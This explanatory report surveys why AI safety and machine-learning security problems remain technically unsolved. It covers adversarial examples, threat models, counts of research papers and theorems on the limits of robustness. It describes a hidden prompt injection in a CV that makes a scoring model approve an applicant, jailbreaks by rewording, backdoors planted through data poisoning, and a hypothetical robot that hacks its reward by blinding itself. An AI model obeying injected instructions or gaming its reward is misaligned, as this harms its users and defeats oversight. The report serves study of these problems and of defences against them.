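# Why AI safety and security problems remain technically unsolved despite research growth since 2016

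## The problems, and what would count as solving them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. Such programs recognise faces, filter spam, steer cars and, as chatbots, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. They also make mistakes that ordinary software does not. Some are accidents, which happen when a program is given something unlike its training data, and others are deliberately provoked. Researchers in two overlapping fields try to prevent both kinds. AI safety in 2016 largely meant preventing accidents, while machine learning security deals with attackers. Both fields have grown many times over since then, yet most of the weaknesses they study still lack a defence that holds against a determined attacker.

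### The list of 2016

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five research problems that they thought were ready for experiments. All five concern accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. The running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean (negative side effects). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision (reward hacking). It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to check every item it picks up (scalable oversight). It should try different ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

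The factory floor is an example of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, with no attacker involved. A more familiar example is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings and then used in a noisy room. It performs badly and often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions, a problem some of the paper's authors had seen in their own systems.

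The 2016 list barely covers attackers. Security gets one line among the neighbouring topics, and deliberately altered inputs appear only as one of several routes to reward hacking, although researchers already knew a good deal about them. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a panda, which the network labels correctly, and an altered copy, which looks the same to a human but gets a wrong label.

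Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), two and a half years before the 2016 list. They altered a set of ordinary pictures so slightly that the changes were hard to see, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the day, labelled every one of them "ostrich". Many altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data, so the flaw could not be a quirk of one training run. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced the slow search for these alterations with one quick calculation per image. On a standard set of handwritten digits, their network misread 89.4% of the altered images.

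The same paper tried the obvious remedy, adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks generated against it. The error rate fell to 17.9%. That is a real improvement, but the test used the same cheap attack that the network had trained on, so a better attack within the same limits could only have done as much damage or more. When the hardened network did misread a digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. (Why such small changes work at all has a mathematical literature of its own.)

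### What the list of 2021 added

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the list. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the first one. The new list has four areas: robustness (withstanding rare events and attackers), monitoring (noticing when something is wrong), alignment (giving systems objectives that match human values) and external safety (protecting the setting in which a model runs, including the computers it runs on). Distribution shift is still included, with examples such as stop signs that are tilted, half hidden or printed on a shirt. Attacks now have their own heading, and the paper describes defences as struggling to keep up with them.

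Several of the additions concern training. Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. Developers gather much of their data from the open web, so someone who uploads a few doctored pictures to a photo-sharing site may influence a model that somebody else trains later. A poisoner can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building and works properly, except that it admits any stranger who wears a particular piece of jewellery. Ordinary testing will miss this unless a tester happens to wear the same piece.

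Another problem is unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, such as how to make a weapon. The result is hard to check because a chatbot may fail every exam question on the subject and still produce the answer when somebody asks in an unusual way. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that it may be hard to tell whether a capability is gone or merely hidden.

Two more weaknesses became prominent with chatbots. Developers use safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, to stop a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a user asks for a convincing scam letter, the chatbot declines, and the user rewords the request until it complies. A universal jailbreak is a single input that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the user doesn't need to find a new wording for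 each one.

In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. An applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and it does. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers could remove the cause of SQL injection because database software can keep commands and data apart. A language model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so there is no boundary between them to enforce. David C thinks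 there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

An attack can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning it acts through tools such as a browser, email or a command line, because whoever steers the agent can do whatever its tools allow. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US standards agency NIST, calls the CV case "indirect" prompt injection to distinguish it from attacks by the user.

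### Threat models

None of these weaknesses can count as fixed until somebody specifies which attacker the fix is meant to stop. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a security claim without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) gives the everyday example of a pirate who wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid, while an automated system looks for copies of the broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture, put a wide border round it or film a television screen. These changes do not have to be imperceptible, because the viewers also want the stream to avoid detection. The only real constraint is that the fight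 must stay watchable.

Most research on adversarial examples had instead assumed an attacker who may change each pixel by no more than a tiny amount, usually written ε. Gilmer and colleagues called such setups toy games with no link to a specific security concern. A defence could stop every attack of this kind and still be useless to the broadcaster. Carlini and colleagues concede that the tiny-change model matches real threats poorly, but argue that a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. If that is right, tests under this model are informative mainly when a defence fails them.

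An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their capabilities. In a white-box test, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the defence. In a black-box test, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues follow an old rule from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Defenders may keep a small secret, such as a password, if they can easily replace it when it leaks.

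Threat models also limit which attack success rates readers can compare. An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets what they wanted. These shares can differ enormously if the attacker makes many attempts at each task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems, warns against comparing success rates across threat models at all, because making a robot follow a path the attacker chose is a different achievement from making it clumsier.

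### Average case and worst case

Average-case robustness is how well a system performs on typical difficult or hostile inputs. Worst-case robustness is how well it performs against the strongest attack its threat model allows. The two can differ greatly. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a neural network still classified 51% of them correctly. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

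Training a network on random noise does not teach it to resist adversarial attacks. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random changes of the same size as the attack's. In two versions of the experiment, these networks misread 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network without this training. *Towards Safe World Models* still had to state in 2026 that resistance to random corruption is no evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

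One common way to write down worst-case performance, which Carlini and colleagues give, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, y the right answer, f the model and L a measure of how wrong its output is. The formula takes the most damaging altered version x' of each input, among all those whose distance D from the original is below ε, and averages the resulting L over inputs. Without the "max", this would be an ordinary average that a few hundred samples could estimate well, but nobody can usually compute the maximum exactly. Testers instead use the best attack they have found, which shows that the damage can be at least that bad but not how much worse it could be.

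### Three meanings of "solved"

**Proof.** A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, for instance that no change smaller than ε will alter the label on a given photograph. But the limits can be narrow. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, cited a leading certified image classifier of the time that was guaranteed to label 77.8% of test pictures correctly when only very small changes were allowed. When the allowed change was tripled, to a level still invisible to people, the guarantee held for 54.6%. The proof may not cover rotating the picture at all.

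A defence meets the **survival** standard when it has withstood adaptive attacks, which people design or tune against that particular defence. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks made before the defence existed. Carlini and colleagues consider static tests necessary but of very little use, because old attacks suit old defences and may fail against a new one for reasons that have nothing to do with security. They advise anyone who invents a defence to try as hard as possible to break it. Even then the evidence is provisional, because the claim is that no attack works and testers can try only some. More time helps, because flaws can go unnoticed for years. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a published proof of the four colour theorem, a result about colouring maps, which stood for years in the nineteenth century before somebody found the flaw.

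**Cost.** A system can be secure because attacking it costs more than any realistic attacker would pay, even if an attack is possible. Much ordinary software is secure only in this sense. FAR.AI observes that most major operating systems almost certainly contain flaws that would give a remote attacker full control, but that most attackers lack the means to find one. It would likewise consider robustness solved if nobody could practically exploit the system to cause a catastrophe, even if somebody could still cheat it out of 10% in a trade.

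Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, object to measuring robustness by the effort an attack takes. They write that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. They are right about that example, because both times are trivial. The objection is weaker when the time needed rises from an afternoon to months of an expert's work. But any such estimate holds only for a given attacker at a given date, and the effort required can fall sharply once somebody publishes or automates the method.

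### Repeated attempts

Much of the cost depends on how many times an attacker has to try. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. All n tries fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each try succeeds 2% of the time, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, slightly better than even odds in 35, and about an 87% chance in 100. A safeguard that cuts the rate tenfold, to 0.2%, lowers the chance over 100 tries to 18%, but the attacker can undo this by trying 1,000 times. The extra tries are a small nuisance for an attacker whose script sends messages automatically, but they may be prohibitive for one who needs a new account every few tries.

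Random testing is a poor guide to the worst case because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, while an attacker who searches deliberately may find one directly.

Real tries are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger from repeated tries. If the 2% is an average over requests of unequal difficulty, the formula overstates the danger for a randomly chosen request. Suppose half of all harmful requests never get through and the other half get through 4% of the time. The average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 100 tries at a randomly chosen request succeeds is 49% instead of 87%. In the extreme case, an attack always works on 2% of requests and never on the rest, so repeating it gains the attacker nothing.

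Detection can also limit the number of tries an attacker gets. David C recommends watching for failed actions by a model's tools, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and the failures may reveal it early. A defender who closes the account after ten tries holds the attacker to the 18% chance of success. But the attacker can learn from each failure. If the success rate per try rises from 2% to 4% after the first 50 tries, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 95%, and a calculation based only on the early tries would underestimate it.

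## How much research there has been

Estimates of how much research there has been on AI safety and security depend heavily on how the field is defined. A review of mostly peer-reviewed work included 383 papers, while a broad automatic count implies about 56,000.

### Three conferences since 2019

The clearest yearly figures come from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. In 2026, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted all 55,794 papers these conferences had accepted since 2019 and labeled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety.

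| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Even without NeurIPS, 2026 had 111 times as many safety papers as 2019. Part of the increase came from the conferences accepting 4.4 times as many papers overall, but safety's share of the total also rose 25-fold. The biggest proportional jump came between 2023 and 2024, when work begun after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 was reaching the conferences.

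The model classified each paper from its title and abstract alone, using four classes: AI safety (risks from the most advanced models and from systems with the wrong goals); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. A paper on protecting image classifiers from adversarial examples could reasonably go under safety or reliability, which probably explains why 2019 has only nine safety papers. Carlini (2018), in a reading list last updated in November 2019, pointed to more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples alone. Many of those appeared elsewhere, but the three conferences surely accepted more than nine. If the model puts older robustness work under reliability and newer work on chatbots under safety, the table exaggerates the growth.

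Papers wrongly classed as safety are probably a smaller problem. In 2019 the model classed only nine of about 2,700 papers as safety, so even if all nine were wrong, it mislabelled at most about 0.3% of the other papers. At that rate, no more than about 180 of the 2,328 papers would be wrongly classed. The rate may have risen since, because more abstracts now mention the safety of language models in passing.

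### Before 2019

The best evidence for 2016 to 2018 comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of the scientific literature that groups papers by their citations. They used keywords such as "adversarial example" and "reward learning" to find 42 clusters, then narrowed these to 13 by reading 20 to 30 titles from each. Finally, they sampled papers from the 13 and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the sampled papers were relevant.

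Eight clusters remained, containing 15,197 papers. Of these, 6,154 were in clusters on robustness, 5,004 in clusters on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and 4,039 in clusters on reward learning (having a system infer what people want). By the brief's estimates, about one paper in six was off-topic. The same map had over 1.9 million papers in AI clusters, so safety made up about 0.8% of AI research.

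The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. They grow slowly from about 2015 and quickly from around 2017, soon after the *Concrete Problems* list and five years before ChatGPT. Most of this early work concerned attackers, and a single cluster of 4,406 papers dealt almost exclusively with adversarial examples. The method may slightly overstate how much of the work concerned attackers, because Toner and Acharya excluded the keyword "distributional shift" as too common across machine learning. They also wondered whether the prestige of adversarial examples had drawn researchers away from related problems.

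### Why the totals differ

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) later produced much larger totals. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the total at about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* put it at about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Output roughly quadrupled over each period, but safety stayed at about 2% of AI research. The newest tables, in ETO's *AI safety*, list 11,829 articles with an American author for 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide.

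Much of the difference comes from what ETO includes. According to its *How we define AI safety*, ETO counts research on explainability, bias, testing and even user training, as well as robustness and alignment. It would count a paper on whether a lending model treats applicants fairly, which the conference figures would put under ethics. ETO trained its classifier on labels from rules of thumb, keeping only rules that were right at least 74% of the time. It mentions publication year as one possible clue. If any of the rules treated newer papers as more likely to be about safety, some of the measured growth comes from the method.

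The three ETO totals do not form a single series either. *Still a drop in the bucket* credits American authors with 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The newer tables list fewer American articles for a period one year later, even though they show American output growing. ETO must have changed its data or its method.

Other compilers define safety research much more narrowly. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* covers work on the safety of transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to reshape society. One of its compilers called papers by Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, "very borderline", because researchers would have done such work even if nobody had worried about transformative AI.

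For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of published research, added papers by following citations, and kept 383 of about 2,780. Papers had to state a need for safe AI, and those that applied to only one narrow use were dropped. The review, which covers research up to November 2023, also shows publications increasing from 2016.

Counts of preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, are higher. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field built from public records, found 351 papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025 on the preprint server arXiv that matched a safety search. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, by a former trader, started from about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's Claude models to pick out the ones about safety. This method favours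 the topics covered by the first 350 papers.

| Count | Papers | Period | Main test for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 | to November 2023 | People read the paper and found a safety motive |
| Three conferences | 2,328 | 2019 to 2026 | A language model judged the title and abstract |
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | nearly 4,000 | from 2020 | Citations, then a language model's judgement |
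| *A Genealogy of AI Safety* | 7,672 | 2021 to 2025 | The preprint matched a keyword search |
| Toner and Acharya | 15,197 | to about 2021 | The paper belonged to a relevant citation cluster |
| ETO | about 56,000 | 2019 to 2024 | A classifier applied a broad definition |

### What the papers are about

Interpretability is the largest topic in the conference figures over all years, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286) and safeguards (199). Adversarial robustness led from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Red-teaming and safeguards are also about attack and defence, and together with adversarial robustness they account for 783 papers, a third of the total and more than interpretability. Many researchers had moved from altered images to jailbreaks, which the classification lists under other headings, so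 the change in ranking does not mean that they lost interest in attacks.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) gives a different history. Its data, which include AI ethics conferences, show that interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while the combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling grew from 18% to 60%. The two accounts differ mainly in the early years, when there were very few papers. The conference figures include just 26 safety papers for 2020, and *Whose Safety?* warns that its shares are unstable in any year with fewer than 50. Reclassifying a handful of papers could change which topic came first. The later figures are based on hundreds of papers and show attack and defence as a large part of the field.

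The research is spread unevenly across topics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists 217 papers on coping with data unlike the training data, 131 on adversarial training and only 29 on finding backdoors. Among the eight kinds of risk in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, noisy or unusual data came first and adversarial attacks came sixth.

### Attack papers and defence papers

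The longest-running count, Carlini's list, covers only papers on adversarial examples. It grew from about 1,000 entries in late 2019 to 13,697 in September 2025, when it stopped, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The Waseda group has continued the list using a classifier trained on the original entries. By 1 September 2026, the group had added 2,806 papers, or about eight a day.

The classifier almost always scores a paper from Carlini's list above one from outside it. But Waseda University includes every paper that scores at least 40%, which lets in some doubtful cases. One entry for August 2026, which scored 73%, is about using machine learning to detect SQL injection, so judging by its title it concerns protecting websites rather than attacking models.

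Neither version of the list separates attacks from defences, and any such split would be rough. Ten of the August 2026 papers scored 99% or more and, judging by their titles, four propose defences, two propose attacks, and four do both or neither (one is about "evading and hardening" malware detectors). Ten titles are too few to establish a ratio for the field, but they suggest that a shortage of people working on defence is not the obvious explanation for the lack of defences that withstand attack.

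### People and money

Counts of researchers are much lower than the paper totals suggest. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, with another 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The estimate adds up the staff of organisations known for safety research, so it misses academics who study the same problems without calling their work AI safety. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that the centre had about 18 technical staff rather than the ten listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing.

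The gap between 600 people and 3,813 preprints in 2025 supports the same conclusion. Those people would have needed to write more than six preprints each, without co-authoring any with each other, to account for all of them.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists $763.6 million in individual grants up to mid-2026. About $128 million dates from 2014 to 2019, $242 million from 2022 and 2023, and $335 million from 2024 onwards. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was the dominant funder in the early years, and government money became important from 2023. Investors put a further $268.5 million into safety start-ups, which the paper counts separately because investors expect a return.

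Little of this directly measures spending on defences. The largest category, at $326.1 million, is "field-building", which includes fellowships and large government programmes. The grants also cover policy work, such as the $55 million used to found CSET in 2019.

The breakdown by topic can also mislead, because AI companies fund much of the research on interpretability themselves and lists of grants omit that spending. Interpretability received only $1.04 million in grants under its own name, which *A Genealogy of AI Safety* treats as a case of research attention far exceeding funding. But the 2025 headcount includes Anthropic's 40 safety staff under interpretability, and their salaries for one year would total several times that sum.

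### Growth and progress

Most of the growth came from outside the organisations set up to work on safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one. Papers without such a link therefore account for about 85% of the increase. The search probably missed around a tenth of the links, which would change the result only slightly. Most university computer science departments count as outside these organisations. Hiring and grants at dedicated safety organisations are therefore a poor guide to how much research is going on.

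The number of papers also does not show how much of the work was useful. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* says that most of the papers in its database were not substantive, and blames academic incentives to publish. That is one newcomer's impression, and some researchers complain instead that much of the work addressed badly defined problems. The record of published defences is firmer evidence. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect. When that happens, the defence and its refutation both add to the count, but users are no better protected. Researchers still learn something, because a failed defence can rule out a whole approach.

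Current models are still vulnerable to jailbreaking, which many of these papers address. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes results from AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use. When testers tried to jailbreak them, safety performance fell for every model tested.

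## What mathematics says about the limits of defence

So many defences have failed that researchers have asked whether a lasting one is possible. Since 2018 they have proved several theorems about the limits of what a defence can achieve. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the data, the model or the attacker, and applies to a real system only to the extent that those assumptions hold.

### How small changes add up

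The simplest account of adversarial examples comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who began with a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and picks a label according to whether the total, its score, is above or below zero. Suppose that an attacker may change each input by at most ε and wants to raise the score. The attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

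$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon\,m\,n$$

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. No single input moves by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs in total. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the image network GoogLeNet with ε = 0.007, which on that network's scale is the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record. If the weights of a linear classifier have an average size of m = 0.01, changing all n = 150,528 inputs by ε in the direction that raises the score adds ε m n, or about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. With weights of equal size, their typical effect is ε m √n, or about 0.027, which is 388 times smaller. This is why a classifier can withstand heavy random noise and still fail under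 a tiny deliberate change.

Whether a shift of 10.5 changes the label depends on how large the scores normally are. If every pixel differed between the classes by much more than ε, normal scores would also grow with n and the attack would fail. The attack succeeds against classifiers that add up many weak clues. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under attack.

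Modern networks are not linear, so the argument applies to them only approximately. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the approximation on networks made up of many linear pieces. The path from a picture to its adversarial version crossed many pieces, typically more than a path in a random direction did, whereas the linear argument, taken literally, implies that both pictures lie on the same piece. The quick attack still works on such networks, but the linear argument does not fully explain why.

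Bad training does not fully explain adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that several kinds of image network have them even with random weights, before any training.

Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that a large enough deep network can represent a function that stays constant around each training picture and still gives different pictures different labels, which a linear classifier cannot do. Robust networks therefore exist in principle, but researchers don't yet know whether training can find them or what that would require.

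### When accuracy depends on fragile clues

Making a classifier robust to adversarial inputs may reduce its accuracy on ordinary ones. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple case in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.

Every example in the model belongs to one of two classes. It has one strong clue, which indicates the right class 95% of the time and which the attacker is too weak to reverse. It also has many weak clues, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred a small distance η on the correct side of zero. With 10,000 weak clues and η = 0.03, any one of them is barely better than a guess, but their average is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change each clue by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the centre of every weak clue's curve to the wrong side of zero, which makes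 their average wrong about 99.9% of the time.

A cleverer classifier cannot escape this. Without an attacker, the strong clue contradicts the weak ones in about 5% of examples, and the weak ones are then right. A classifier with 99% accuracy can side with the strong clue in at most a fifth of these cases, because a fifth of 5% is 1%. But the attacker can make the other 95% of examples look exactly the same, with the strong clue right and the weak ones reversed. The classifier gets at most a fifth of those right, which is 19% of all examples. In general, if the strong clue is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

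$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

At 96% ordinary accuracy this limit rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue scores 95% with or without an attacker.

More data would not help, because the conflict is in the data themselves. Experiments are needed to show whether photographs contain the same conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it with full data sets. The reduction fits the theorem but does not prove that the loss is unavoidable for real pictures.

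*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces the same trade-off to shortcuts, correlations that hold only in the setting where the training data came from. It proposes relying on features that cause the label instead. This is more promising against distribution shift than against attackers, who may be able to alter a cause as easily as a shortcut.

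### How much data and how large a model

Even where a robust and accurate classifier exists, learning it may take more examples than learning one that is only accurate. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes that form round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on opposite sides of the origin. The spread of the clouds is chosen so that a learner can classify new points with 99% accuracy after seeing one example. A learner that must also withstand changes of up to ε in every coordinate needs about ε²√d examples, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. For 150,528 inputs, √d is about 388.

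The proof relies on the learner's uncertainty about where the centres are. After n examples, each coordinate of the learner's best estimate of a centre has a size of about $\sqrt{n/\sqrt{d}}$. As long as this is below ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every point in one class and add it to every point in the other. As far as the learner can tell, both clouds then lie in the same place, and any classifier gets about half the points wrong. The result holds for every learning algorithm, however much computing power it uses.

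For other kinds of data, robustness does not require more examples. Suppose that every value in an input is either −1 or +1, like the pixels of a black-and-white picture, and that an attacker can change each value by less than 1. Rounding each value back to the nearer of the two undoes the attack, so one example is enough again. When Schmidt and colleagues built a similar step into networks for handwritten digits, the networks needed far fewer examples to become robust. The step made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. A network trained on CIFAR-10 learned to resist attacks on nearly all its training pictures but on only 47% of new ones, as one would expect from a shortage of data.

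The extra examples may be easier to obtain than they sound. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split a classifier's errors under attack into wrong answers and unstable ones. You can check whether a small change to a picture alters the model's answer without knowing the right answer, so unlabelled pictures can supply much of the missing data. But Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for similar artificial data that extra examples can widen the gap between the error rates of robust and standard models. They also worked out whether and when the gap starts to shrink.

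Size is another possible cost. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A model with a small L is smooth and therefore hard to fool with small changes. They proved that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow must have, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

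$$L \ge \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Merely fitting the examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

A smooth function of very many inputs has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so if the labels are random, the chance that one particular function with constant L matches all n of them is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with p parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the data. This rearranges into the formula above.

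Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs. They guessed that the photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, and estimated that a good robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Researchers were then training networks for robustness on ImageNet with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call this reasoning highly speculative. Their law concerns how well a model fits its training examples, and its link to accuracy on new pictures under attack is an open problem. A developer may also avoid the requirement by stopping training before the model begins to fit the noise.

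Later work has tested how much the law depends on its assumptions. The original proof needs data in which extreme values are very rare. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes this condition but gets weaker bounds. In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Peter (2026) showed that a milder condition preserves the full law if the model is not too large for the number of examples. For much larger models, the proven minimum for a smooth fit falls from about nd parameters to about n√d, and for some data the lower figure is the true minimum. Peter also reports that the law grew from a 2021 conjecture about two-layer networks, which Shmalo came within a logarithmic factor of proving in July 2026.

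A large model is not necessarily robust. Peter cites a 2023 study in which random-feature models, a simple family, stayed fragile at every size.

### Geometry and the reply from human vision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived a more general limit from the shape of high-dimensional space. Imagine that every picture is a point on the surface of a sphere, and that a classifier labels half of the surface "cat" and the other half "dog". On an ordinary globe, most points are far from the border between the halves. In very many dimensions, nearly all the surface is close to it, however the classifier draws the border. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how little a region can grow when it expands by a fixed distance. On a sphere in n dimensions, the share of a class that the classifier either gets wrong or that lies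 within a distance ε of another label is at least

$$1 - V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

where V is the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the whole sphere. If the cats fill one half evenly, V is 2. With 150,528 dimensions, at least 99.93% of cats are then either mislabelled or within a hundredth of the sphere's radius of the "dog" region.

Real pictures fit better in a cube, with each colour value between 0 and 1. The corresponding share is at least

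$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where ε is now the length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squares) and U is the highest density of the class. U becomes enormous when the pictures in a class resemble one another. Suppose that a class merely leaves a tenth of every colour value's range unused and fills the rest evenly. Then U is about $10^{6888}$, and the formula guarantees adversarial examples only when the typical change reaches about 33 of the 255 brightness steps in every colour value. Anyone would notice that. Real classes are probably much more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to match.

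If the attacker may instead change each value by at most 8 brightness steps, this formula gives a negative share, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues found that no formula for the cube could do much better, because some sets expand almost as slowly as this one allows.

Shafahi and colleagues also found that the number of pixels is not the main reason images are easy to attack. If someone enlarges a digit by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, the change needed to defeat every possible classifier grows in proportion. In an experiment, CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with almost the same number of inputs, with or without adversarial training, probably because the photographs are more varied. They concluded that the question in their title is "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how a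 change is measured.

Human vision gives a reason to doubt that such limits explain the failures of present models. The theorem covers every classifier, including a person sorting pictures. People largely do not fall for imperceptible attacks on ordinary photographs, so the theorem cannot guarantee that such attacks exist. Schmidt and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier theorem of the same kind, and the researchers who proved that theorem acknowledged that it also applied to human vision.

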